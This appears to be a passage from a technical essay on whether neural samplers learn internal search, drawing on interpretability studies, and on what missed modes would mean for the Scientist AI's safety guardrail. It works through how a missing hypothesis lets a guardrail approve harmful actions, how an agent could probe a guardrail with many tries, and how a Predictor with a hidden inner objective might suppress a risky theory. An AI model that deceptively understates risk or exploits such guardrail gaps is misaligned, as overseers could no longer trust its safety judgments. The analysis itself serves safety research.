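*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes another shortcut. If a program turns random numbers, called seeds, into strings so that a larger seed never gives an alphabetically earlier string, then all the strings that begin with 01 come from one unbroken interval of seeds, and the interval's length gives their total probability. With 20-bit seeds, binary search finds each end of the interval in about 20 steps, however many strings lie in between. The message-passing algorithms in the last section are also a shortcut, since they never try out complete solutions.

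For formulas with no structure of this kind, the best general solvers search. They either assign values and backtrack when they reach a contradiction, or start from a bad assignment and repair it. A network trained on such formulas might learn to do something similar, but whether it does is an empirical question. Having to compute something new for each query does not show that the network searches, because it may instead have learned a method like elimination, or it may get the probabilities wrong. A network with a fixed number of layers and no scratch space has little room for a long search, so on the hardest queries it is more likely to miss a mode.

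## Whether a trained sampler would search internally

Repeated layers or scratch space would give a sampler room to search on each query, but training might not produce a network that uses it that way. On a hard query, a policy that lacks the right computation gives wrong probabilities and has a high balance loss, which search would lower. If the network can represent a search, and gradient descent can find the weights for it, training may select those weights even though nobody designed the network to search.

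### Where the selection argument can fail

The loss often doesn't reflect the missing solutions, although the argument assumes it does. The collapsed three-bit sampler had an average loss near zero on its own paths even though it missed half the target, so weights that produced the missing half as well would hardly have lowered the loss. The loss became large only when paths from another source reached the missing strings. So training selects strongly for search only if the training paths already include what the search would find.

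Finding a solution is also not enough, because the policy has to output the right probability. A standard policy network is deterministic, and randomness enters only when the program samples a step from its output. A network that stopped searching at its first solution would therefore favour that solution every time and miss the others. If it instead searched both branches, found a solution in each, and gave each branch probability 1/2, its average loss on the earlier formula with twenty brackets would be about 48, even with the best-fitting Z, because about a million solutions have x1 true and only one has x1 false. To minimise the balance loss, the network needs the total reward in each branch, which search provides only when the branch has few solutions or when the network can estimate the total from the ones it finds.

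The network must also have enough computation to run the search. A network that runs its layers 64 times per construction step can revise its candidates about 64 times, perhaps handling several in parallel. That would not be enough for a formula that requires a good solver to reverse a million choices. Internal search is therefore most plausible on queries of intermediate difficulty. Gradient descent must also be able to build the search procedure gradually, but part of a procedure may be useless without the rest. For example, generating candidates doesn't lower the loss until another part of the network can test them.

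Meanwhile, several kinds of computation compete with search to lower the same loss:

- **Stored answers.** If training reuses a limited set of queries, the weights can hold a solution for each one.
- **Shortcuts.** Suppose a program generates formulas by choosing a hidden solution and then drawing three-variable clauses that it satisfies. Of the seven ways to satisfy a clause, each variable's sign agrees with the hidden solution in four. Counting signs therefore gives better-than-chance guesses without any search.
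- **Fixed approximations.** The network can run a set number of rounds of message passing on every query. The result depends on the query, but the network never proposes a complete solution.
- **Accepted error.** If one training query in a thousand is hard, a loss of 48 on it adds only 0.048 to the average. Gradient descent may make more progress elsewhere.

A trained network could use all of these on different queries, or combine them on one.

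### What would count as evidence

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. These requirements suggest four signs of planning in a sampler, though each has other possible explanations.

| Sign | How it could arise without search |
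| --- | --- |
| A simple classifier can read complete candidates from the activations before the sampler writes them | The architecture passes on information from the query in readable form |
| The candidate changes between layers or loops | The network deduces the answer piece by piece |
| More internal iterations bring the samples closer to the target | Elimination and message passing also need many steps |
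| Altering the candidate's representation changes the samples predictably | The representation holds a finished answer that some other method produced |

Evidence of search should therefore show that the network represents at least two incompatible candidates for one query and drops or downweights one of them because of a flaw or a low reward.

The first sign can be particularly misleading. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) examined the activations of SynFlowNet, a GFlowNet that builds molecules from documented chemical reactions. Using 32,054 molecules, they trained linear probes (simple classifiers or regressions) to predict chemical properties from the activations. The probes explained 58.6% of the variance in drug-likeness on the trained network and 58.1% on an untrained network with the same architecture. The information came from how the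 network encodes molecules, and the probes did not detect what training had added.

A S and colleagues did not test how the network chooses its next step, and they can't test that network now because its weights no longer exist. *GFlowState* (Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays a GFlowNet's samples, construction paths and step probabilities during training. The tool can reveal neglected regions, but it shows the policy's outputs and not the computation behind them. No published study appears to have looked for search inside a GFlowNet policy, so the available evidence comes from networks trained on other tasks.

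### Planning in Sokoban agents

The clearest case of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied an agent with three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move. The agent learned by reinforcement learning and had no built-in model of the game and no search algorithm to imitate.

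The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that read the agent's activations did far better than probes that read the board. When they made the agent stand still for five moves, which allowed 15 extra internal iterations, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved. Some decoded plans at first contained an obvious but impossible route but later switched to a longer one that worked.

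To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They altered the activations so that the agent represented the long route as its plan. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes of similar size. When the plan concerned the route of a box, the rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32%.

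In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out part of the algorithm from the weights of a network with the same design. Particular channels of the hidden state store planned moves. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another route develop. Conflicting routes suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

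This account was tested by erasing the channels' stored values. Erasing the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. Four other independently trained networks showed the same kind of structure.

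This Sokoban agent generates, compares and discards candidate plans, so it meets the definition of internal search. But it differs from a GFlowNet sampler in three important ways. The agent needs only one working plan, so it helps that competition leaves only the strongest route, but the same competition would remove modes in a sampler. The agent also keeps its hidden state between moves, while a standard GFlowNet keeps only the partial object. The path memory that da Silva and colleagues added to GFlowNets could store candidates between construction steps, but they did not examine what it stores. A Sokoban plan also fits onto a grid of activations with one location per square, while the variables of a logical formula have no such layout.

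### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so that it chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not.

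For each puzzle, they slightly altered the position to make the correct move less attractive. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations at one square with those from the altered position. When they did this in the tenth layer at the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most sensitive one in each puzzle gave an average reduction of only 0.55. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

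These tests follow a single best line of play, so they show look-ahead but not a comparison of alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such a comparison in 609 puzzles. Disrupting the squares in one line often made the network choose the other line. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh in the sequence, although the effects depended strongly on the type of position and the seventh move was hard to decode. These results suggest that the network compares a few lines at shallow depth, but the mechanism is known in less detail than in the Sokoban work.

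A network can also find a solution and then not use it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) decoded the move that each layer of the same network would choose. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was a different move, even though the signs of look-ahead were still present. The later layers tended to favour safe moves, and when the activations were steered against this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A sampler could similarly represent a mode in its middle layers and give it almost no probability in the output, so missing modes do not prove that a network did not search.

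Unlike the Sokoban agents, Leela was trained on data produced by search. During its training games, a tree search explored many continuations, and the network learned to predict the share of visits each move received. It could therefore have learned to predict the results of search without searching internally. The look-ahead findings suggest that it also learned some of the search process, although training rewarded this only insofar as it improved predictions. Because the training target is a probability distribution, Leela's training is a little closer to GFlowNet training than the Sokoban agents' is. But the visits concentrate on the strongest moves, so a network can predict them well without estimating how much reward every alternative leads to.

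### Graph search and networks that repeat their layers

Other experiments give reasons to doubt that networks learn search easily. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) trained small transformers on a simple task. Given a graph of one-way connections, a start and a goal, the network had to name the next node on a path to the goal. The researchers could generate unlimited examples, so a lack of data could not explain a failure.

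The choice of training examples made a large difference. In ordinary random graphs, problems that require looking many steps ahead are exponentially rare, and a network trained on them did poorly on such problems, as we would expect if training leaves errors on rare, hard queries uncorrected. A second network, trained on examples that ruled out shortcuts and covered all distances equally, was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes. When the training examples required at most 12 steps of look-ahead, the network also solved problems requiring 13 or 14 steps, but not more.

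Saparov and colleagues then traced how the successful networks work. For each node, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges overlapping sets, so the distance covered can double from layer to layer. The researchers call this search, but it doesn't fit the definition used here well, because the network computes reachability for all nodes at once and doesn't propose a path and then reject it. The procedure resembles dynamic programming, and it shows that a network can learn a different method for a task that people solve by search.

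Even this method was hard to learn on larger graphs. With eight layers and 14 random starts per size, the share of networks that learned the task shrank towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not reliably learn the task sooner, and training networks to write out intermediate search steps did not remove the difficulty. Graph reachability has fast algorithms, and the training data always gave a correct next step. A sampler for general formulas has a harder problem to solve and gets less direct feedback.

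Networks that apply the same layers repeatedly could search by revising a candidate on each repetition. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) reports that harder puzzles depend more on the number of loops, with improvements up to about 64 loops. But extra loops can also carry out a chain of deductions, which needs computation for each puzzle but not search. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), an iterative network took more iterations to solve Sudoku puzzles with longer chains of dependent deductions, with a correlation of 0.85, and it seemed to make the deductions one after another.

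Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found a different pattern in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, another network that repeats one module. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, its average error falls smoothly with each repetition, but the error on an individual puzzle usually stays level for many repetitions and then drops suddenly to zero. In some failures, the network settles on a wrong answer. These answers tend to be ones where small changes would not reduce the number of rule violations, as when a local search gets stuck.

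Ren and Liu describe this as guessing. A guess followed by a test and another guess would be a crude form of search, but the sudden jumps alone don't show that the network tests anything. The network also sometimes abandons correct answers, and on very easy puzzles it kept a correct solution only about 75% of the time until they added easier training examples. Combining those examples with altered versions of the input and several copies of the model raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 96.9%. Much of the additional searching therefore happened outside the network, where an observer could see the competing answers.

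Repetition need not add a new kind of computation either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that looped language models often settle into a fixed cycle of internal states, and that the stages of computation within each cycle resemble those of a network without loops.

All the Sudoku networks learned from puzzles with one correct solution, and the training data included that solution. A sampler trained on a reward must find the solutions itself or get them from an outside source, and then divide probability among them.

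### How training choices could favour search

No experiment has tested how training choices affect internal search in a GFlowNet, so what follows is reasoning from the evidence above.

The variety of queries probably matters most. If each batch contains new formulas, storing answers to old ones will not lower the loss, so training favours a general method. That method can still be a shortcut that works across the whole family, such as using sign counts in formulas built around a hidden solution. To favour search, training has to include many queries on which shortcuts and message passing fail.

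Long training gives gradient descent more time to find a general procedure, but it may favour memorization when the set of queries is limited. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a recurrent transformer solved 51.4% of 500 held-out Sudoku puzzles after its fourth epoch of training but 25.4% after its sixth. A second recurrent design fell from 48.4% to 9.6% over the same period. These figures don't establish the cause, but they show that more training can't be assumed to produce a more general method.

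A network with more layers, or one that applies its layers repeatedly, can carry out longer procedures. If the designer also allows written reasoning, as Hu and colleagues do for language models, training may lead the model to search in the text rather than within its layers. Their method starts from a pretrained language model, which may already contain useful procedures, so GFlowNet training might only have to strengthen one, whereas a policy that starts from random weights has to learn every part.

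Training on paths supplied by an outside search could have two opposite effects. The loss would reflect missing modes, which strengthens the pressure on the network to compute where they are. But the network could also store the answers or copy regularities in them. Which effect dominates may depend on whether the queries repeat. Storing the answers is easier than computing them when the set of queries is fixed. If every query is new, the network can't store the answers, and the supplied paths mainly provide corrections where its own method fails. Leela is a partial precedent for this second case, since it learned look-ahead from the results of an external search over a very large variety of positions.

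### An experiment that could separate the explanations

One could test these possibilities on logical problems with 20 binary variables. Each problem has about a million possible assignments, which is few enough for a program to list all the solutions but too many for a network of ordinary width to check in parallel. Ten variables would be too few, because a layer with 1,024 units could have one for each assignment.

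The queries would come from three families with similar numbers of solutions: parity equations, which can be solved by elimination; formulas that link only neighbouring variables, which can be solved by dynamic programming; and random formulas with three variables per clause. Researchers could grade the random formulas by how often a standard solver has to reverse a choice while listing all the solutions. If a sampler shows the same signs on all three families, those signs probably do not indicate search.

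Each sampler would take a formula as input and choose one variable at a time, with reward 1 for a solution and 4^−20 for any other assignment. Some samplers would run the same block of layers between 1 and 64 times per choice and, for comparison, others would have the same number of separate layers. Half of the training runs would use new formulas in every batch, and half would reuse 10,000 formulas. Within each half, some runs would include paths to solutions from an exact solver, and others would use only the sampler's own paths.

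The researchers could measure accuracy directly. Nearly all the reward lies on the solutions, so the total variation distance depends only on the probability that the sampler gives each solution and the share of its samples that are not solutions. They would test new formulas and examine the activations before the sampler chooses its first variable, because later states already contain part of an answer. The explanations predict different results:

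| Explanation | Accuracy on new formulas | Effect of more loops | What probes can decode | Effect of altering it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored answers | Poor, even if good on old formulas | Little or none | Solutions to old formulas only | Changes samples on old formulas only |
| Shortcuts | Good until the regularity is removed | Small, and ends early | A tendency for each variable | Mostly affects that variable |
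| Fixed approximation | Good except where interactions mislead it | Levels off after a similar number at every hardness | Gradual estimates for each variable | Spreads to connected variables |
| Accepted error | Poor on hard formulas | Little on hard formulas | No solutions to hard formulas | No systematic effect |
| Internal search | Good on fairly hard formulas | More loops needed as the solver reverses more choices | Competing candidates, some of which disappear | Weakening one candidate favours the others |

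The last column gives the most direct test. Suppose a formula has exactly two solutions, and only one of them sets the first variable to true. An exact sampler would set that variable to true with probability 1/2. If the network compares the two solutions, weakening its representation of the solution where the variable is true should push that probability below 1/2, and weakening the other should push it above. Random changes of the same size should have no consistent effect. Probes on an untrained network and on the raw formula would serve as controls, for the reason shown in the SynFlowNet study.

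The researchers should also look for assignments that violate a single clause. A network that searches might represent such an assignment in an early loop and drop it later. If they removed the violated clause from the query, the assignment would become a solution, and the network should keep it. Message passing would also respond to the missing clause, but it would adjust its estimates for individual variables without holding a complete assignment.

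Failing to find candidates in the network would count against internal search only if the sampler were accurate on new, hard formulas. If it were inaccurate on them at every depth, the likelier explanation would be that training had left the error uncorrected. Accurate samples without decodable candidates would be harder to interpret, since the network might use a method nobody has thought of or store its candidates in a form that linear probes can't decode.

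## What missed modes and internal search would mean for the Scientist AI

The Scientist AI would use sampled hypotheses to estimate risks, so a sampler that misses a hypothesis could make a dangerous action look safe. Internal search might find the missing hypothesis. But a network that can search for hypotheses already has some of the machinery for finding ways to reach a goal, and the Scientist AI is meant to have no goals.

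### The design in 2025 and in 2026

In the February 2025 version of the Scientist AI, a world model generates theories as cause-and-effect relationships between statements, and an inference machine averages over these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The inference machine is also a neural network and can train on synthetic examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on one page although playing well takes a large network.

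For this version, Bengio and colleagues name GFlowNet objectives among the methods for approximating the posterior over theories, and suggest GFlowNet tools for training the inference machine. They also propose using GFlowNets to generate informative experiments and to find short explanations while the system answers a question. They mention other methods too, such as diffusion models, but acknowledge that researchers have so far applied these methods only in narrow domains, to theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate.

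The July 2026 revision centres on a Predictor, which estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true. The Predictor can answer a query directly or average over further statements that a second model, the Explainer, proposes. If the query is a mathematical conjecture, for example, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch. The Predictor would then estimate the probability that the sketch is correct, and the probability that the conjecture is true both if the sketch is correct and if it is not.

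The revision mentions GFlowNets only in the title of a 2022 paper by Deleu and colleagues, which a footnote cites as an early implementation. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a learned amortized proposal model but do not say how to train it. They also leave the Predictor's training objective open, apart from requiring that it be zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. Trajectory balance averaged over a sampler's own paths would fail such a requirement, because it can reach zero even when the sampler misses whole regions. The problems in the earlier sections therefore affect the revised design only if its builders use a GFlowNet or another amortized sampler that loses modes similarly.

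### One missing theory

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and a safety check blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is 1% or more. In this made-up example, three theories fit the data:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if true | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
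| Total | 1 | | 0.048 |

With all three theories, the estimated risk is 4.8% and the check blocks the action. If the sampler never generates C, the shares of A and B rise to 74% and 26%, the estimate falls to 0.34%, and the check allows the action. C has only 5% of the posterior but contributes 93% of the estimated risk. A sampler without C is still very close to the target by the usual measures, with a total variation distance and a reverse divergence of 0.05 each.

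The guardrail in the revision instead withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system stayed silent. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% when the system stays silent. With all three theories, releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 51, but without C it multiplies them by only 3.4. A guardrail that blocks tenfold increases would therefore allow the answer when C is missing, which is the same mistake the 1% check makes.

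The revised design can include risks from a theory that the Explainer never proposes. Suppose the Explainer proposes only the statement "theory A is true". The Predictor gives it a probability of 70%, then estimates the risk separately for the cases where A is true and where A is false. The correct risk if A is false is 15.8%, and averaging the two cases gives 4.8% again, even though the Explainer hasn't proposed C. But the 15.8% comes mostly from C. A Predictor that accounts for no alternative to A except B would use 1% instead, for an average of 0.37%. The Predictor also learns about unobserved statements partly by training on the ones the Explainer proposes, so if the Explainer never proposes C, the Predictor is less likely to estimate the risk correctly for the case where A is false.

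In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed giving the system all existing human theories as candidates. This would prevent it from neglecting a theory that scientists have already proposed, but would not guarantee that it finds better ones. In the revision, the training data record most text as a claim by a source, so "X" becomes "the author wrote X", and the Explainer must consider whether X is true whenever a query involves such a claim. Both remedies can help only if someone has already thought of C. If C is in an old journal article, the 2025 proposal would supply it. The revision's rule would supply it only for queries that involve the article's claim, and a query about the agent's action might not.

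### Margins and abstention

The safety guarantee that Bengio and colleagues propose does not cover harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. A single risk estimate that is too low because the sampler missed C would be such a mistake.

The Scientist AI proposal discusses the objection that exact posteriors are usually impossible to compute. Its accuracy claims apply in the limit of enough data and computation, and the Explainer is supposed to reduce the error when computation is limited. For the remaining error, the proposal recommends conservative margins and having the system abstain when its uncertainty is large. It also states that approximation errors alone give the Predictor no incentive to steer the world.

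With a margin of δ, the guardrail requires the Predictor's estimate to be below 1% minus δ. If the estimate is within δ of the true posterior probability, this ensures that the true probability is below 1%, but the developers have to know δ. In the example, the error is 4.5 percentage points, so a margin large enough to cover it would block every action. A margin in log-odds is less extreme, but allowing for the 15-fold error in the odds would still lower the threshold from 1% to about 0.07%. The guardrail would then block actions that carry a 0.1% risk under every theory.

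A developer who doesn't know that C is missing has no reason to choose such a margin. A natural way to estimate the error is to measure how much the sampled theories disagree. With 1,000 samples from the full posterior, the usual 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 3.6% to 6.0%. With 1,000 samples from the sampler that misses C, the interval is about 50 times narrower, from 0.31% to 0.36%. Losing C makes the estimate look more certain, so a rule that abstains under uncertainty is less likely to abstain.

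In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguish missing a mode from getting the details of a known one slightly wrong, and they offer confidence intervals only for the second problem. They compare the first to the problem of a visually impaired person who has to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter, and who can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot.

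Margins and abstention could still help if something other than the sampler's own output raised the uncertainty. For example, developers could compare the averaged estimate with the Predictor's direct answer, or train several samplers separately and check whether they find the same theories. They could also test the sampler on known theories without calculating Z. The product of prior and likelihood for C is one fourteenth of that for A, so a sampler that has produced A 737 times in 1,000 draws should have produced C about 53 times. If it has never produced C, it has probably lost it. But the separately trained samplers may all miss the same theory, and the last check requires someone to know about C already.

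A capable agent could also find the guardrail's errors by trying many actions. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that proposes 1,000 such actions independently has a 63% chance of at least one approval. The 2025 paper therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. The revision leaves adversarial queries to future work. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, present the Predictor as one of several layers, alongside limits on what the agent can access, independent verification and monitoring. For example, a limit on the agent's network access would still apply if the Predictor had missed C.

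### An optimizer inside the Predictor

A different objection is that training might produce a network that contains an optimizer with its own objective, even though the training objective rewards only accurate probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019. Such an inner optimizer could give accurate answers most of the time and understate risks when that served its objective. The Sokoban agents show that training can produce internal search without anyone designing it. But a network that searches for theories that fit the data would also need a preference about what happens in the world to contain an inner optimizer in this sense.

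An outside observer may be unable to tell a suppressed theory from a missed one. A Predictor that never represented C would put the risk at 0.34%, but a Predictor that found C and left it out to get the action approved could give the same figure. Even finding C in the network's activations would not prove deception, since the chess network failed to play some correct moves that its middle layers had found.

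The reply in the revision is about which Predictors training is likely to produce. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, according to the exact posterior, deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. They consider harms that require many wrong safety judgments, such as an AI escaping human oversight.

First, they argue that training gives no direct push towards such harms. The data are fixed, and no part of training may reward a Predictor for what its answers cause after deployment. Second, they argue that dangerous Predictors are rare among all Predictors with about the same loss. At a given loss, there are many ways to be wrong, and very few of them have the errors in just the places that would let a harmful plan through. These two arguments correspond to the two factors in their main bound:

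```
probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor  ≤  C_bad · R_shell
```

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any loss level before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the bound gives no information.

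To illustrate how small R_shell could be, Bengio and colleagues consider a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong approvals per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all of them. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence.

Bengio and colleagues also expect the Explainer to make hidden goals easier to detect. Its statements are in ordinary language, and the Predictor's probabilities for them must be consistent with each other. An inner optimizer would therefore either appear in the explanations or cause errors that raise the loss. They concede that this is only a partial answer, because a network might hold beliefs that it cannot express in such statements.

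A related worry is that the posterior itself could favour a theory containing a hidden agent. The 2025 paper argues in reply that the prior penalizes length, so using ten extra bits to describe the agent makes a theory 1,024 times less probable.

### What the safety argument assumes

The proof of the bound is short. It multiplies the two factors at each loss level and adds up the results. Most of the safety argument lies in the premises, which the revision supports in different ways:

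| Premise | Support in the revision |
| --- | --- |
| The training objective is zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior | A requirement for any future design |
| Training gives no preference to Predictors because of what their answers cause | A requirement that is hard to verify from the Predictor's behaviour |
| Dangerous Predictors are very rare at every loss level | A geometric argument, with no proof for any specific harm |
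| Training does not greatly multiply their share | An argument from the lack of any reward for consequences |
| A guardrail based on the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable | An assumption to check for each deployment |
| With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior on the queries it will face | An assumption |

The fifth premise is needed because small risks can compound. If each of 100 approved answers multiplied the odds of harm by 1.05, all 100 together could multiply the odds by about 130. Given the last two premises, safety in the limit of unlimited training follows without the bound. The bound covers a Predictor that has not reached that limit. Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors at one loss level would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing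 to find any would not prove it.

A missed theory affects both factors because the errors it causes are not independent. If C describes how a certain kind of accident happens, a Predictor that lacks C will underestimate the risk in every query where that accident is possible. If 1% of Predictors lacked C, that 1% would make all of these errors together. The mistake would be honest but coordinated, so it would not clearly fall under the exclusion for honest mistakes.

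The geometric argument for a small R_shell depends heavily on how many independent ways a Predictor can be wrong. In the simplest case, the revision treats a Predictor's errors as a vector with roughly one dimension per query and assumes that every direction is equally likely. Suppose 1% of the dimensions matter for some harm, and the harm occurs only if at least 10% of the squared error falls on them. Fewer than one Predictor in 10^150 meets this condition with 10,000 dimensions, but about one in 800 does with 100 dimensions. (The inequality printed in the revision gives one in 1,400 for 100 dimensions, which is too low because two of its terms are in the wrong order.) A missed theory changes many answers at once, so there are far fewer independent errors than queries. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could stop being rare if harmful errors line up with common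 ones.

Training could also raise C_bad without rewarding consequences. An untrained sampler may occasionally produce a hard-to-reach theory, and on-policy training can make nearly every run stop producing it. Most lost theories would be unrelated to harm, but an unusual mechanism for a catastrophe could be both hard to find and essential for a risk estimate. No experiment has measured how often both are true.

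### A reward that depends only on prior and data

With a fixed backward policy, GFlowNet training is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning. One could object that the Scientist AI would therefore rely on a method that its designers blame for much of the danger from AI agents. One of the 2025 paper's answers is that the Scientist AI has no explicit reward signal, but a GFlowNet does have one.

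The same paper also gives a better answer, which is that training depends only on a fixed prior and a fixed dataset. The sampler's "actions" are steps such as adding an arrow to a causal diagram, which change the theory but not the data. For a theory in which a drug causes a side effect, the sampler can't increase the reward by making patients ill. By contrast, an agent rewarded for reducing hospital infections gets its reward through what happens to patients, and it might increase that reward by discouraging tests. The exploration methods in the earlier sections preserve this difference, because novelty bonuses and rewards based on a sampler's loss also depend only on computations during training.

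The difference would disappear if the system were trained on the outcomes of its own published predictions. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail causes customers to withdraw their money, so that the bank fails with the predicted probability. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a forecast of 50% has an average loss of 0.69, and a forecast of 99% has an average loss of 0.056. Training on these outcomes would therefore favour forecasts that make the world easier to predict.

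The revision forbids this kind of feedback. Later observations may be used only in a new dataset for a new training run, and developers may not choose between versions of the Predictor based on their accuracy after deployment. A company that kept the version whose forecasts came true most often would break the second rule, even if its training code met every requirement.

### When a hypothesis is a plan

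Internal search in a theory sampler would not by itself make the sampler an agent. The search may use computations similar to those in a search over actions, but it discards hypotheses because they fit the data badly or are too complicated. In a search over actions, candidates are discarded because they lead to unwanted outcomes, and something then carries out the chosen action in the world.

The distinction becomes less clear when the hypotheses are about plans. Suppose a user asks which plan people followed, given that a certain disease was eliminated. The posterior probability of a plan is proportional to how likely people were to try it, multiplied by its chance of success:

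| Plan | Prior probability | Chance of success | Posterior probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.01 | 32% |
| Ambitious | 0.09 | 0.10 | 32% |
| Drastic | 0.01 | 0.99 | 35% |

The drastic plan rises from 1% to 35% because it works. The reward is still a fixed function of prior beliefs and data, but the sampler now searches for effective actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that sampling probable plans could resemble maximizing a reward, and that a goal that is hard to achieve safely could lead to plans that exploit loopholes in the safety rules. Their main protection is to have a second copy of the Scientist AI check the answer for harm. If both copies use samplers that miss the same theory, the second may approve the plan for the same reason the first proposed it.

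Critics argue that the proposal doesn't address what would happen if it succeeded. If someone asked how to cure cancer, they say, the system could output steps that include building an AI agent to solve the problem. They see this as an instance of an old argument against "tool AI", that a system that only answers questions can still lead to the same alignment failures as an agent. Even an entirely honest answer could be dangerous if people followed it.

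Bengio and colleagues agree that users could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. They propose technical guardrails but say that laws and treaties are also necessary. In the revised design, an external program may plan and act while the Predictor checks its proposals. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch to fix a weakness. The Predictor would estimate whether the patch would work, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The combined system would be an agent, and the safety argument for the Predictor does not cover it.

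Another criticism is that a good scientist has to act. Critics argue that actively seeking information is usually the best way to do science, so laboratories that let their AI explore will stay ahead of those that do not. They add that passive data cannot identify the correct causal model without further assumptions, since two variables may be correlated because either causes the other, because they share a cause, or because of how the data were selected. They see a conflict between aiming to learn causes and relying on a plan based on conditional probabilities.

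A Bayesian sampler can partly answer this criticism by keeping several causal models that fit the data equally well and by including causal assumptions in its prior, such as that causes come before their effects. Some uncertainty will remain that only experiments can remove. The 2025 paper proposes a GFlowNet that samples experiments according to their expected information gain, for humans or simulations to carry out. This GFlowNet would be searching over actions, though its reward would be an estimate of information gained. An experiment that interferes with the source of the data might appear very informative, so Bengio and colleagues would exclude such experiments. It is not yet known whether this approach could keep up with agents that run their own experiments.

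Critics also doubt that developers can obtain suitable training data. They argue that a model would be hard to train without human-written data, but that one trained on human text might learn to play a malicious character. In response, the revision proposes recording most text as claims by particular sources and not starting from a pretrained language model. The short-term plan of 2025, however, does start from one and fine-tunes it as a guardrail. The revision specifies what converting text into attributed claims must achieve, but it does not provide a finished algorithm or test whether a Predictor trained on such data would avoid imitating the people it describes.
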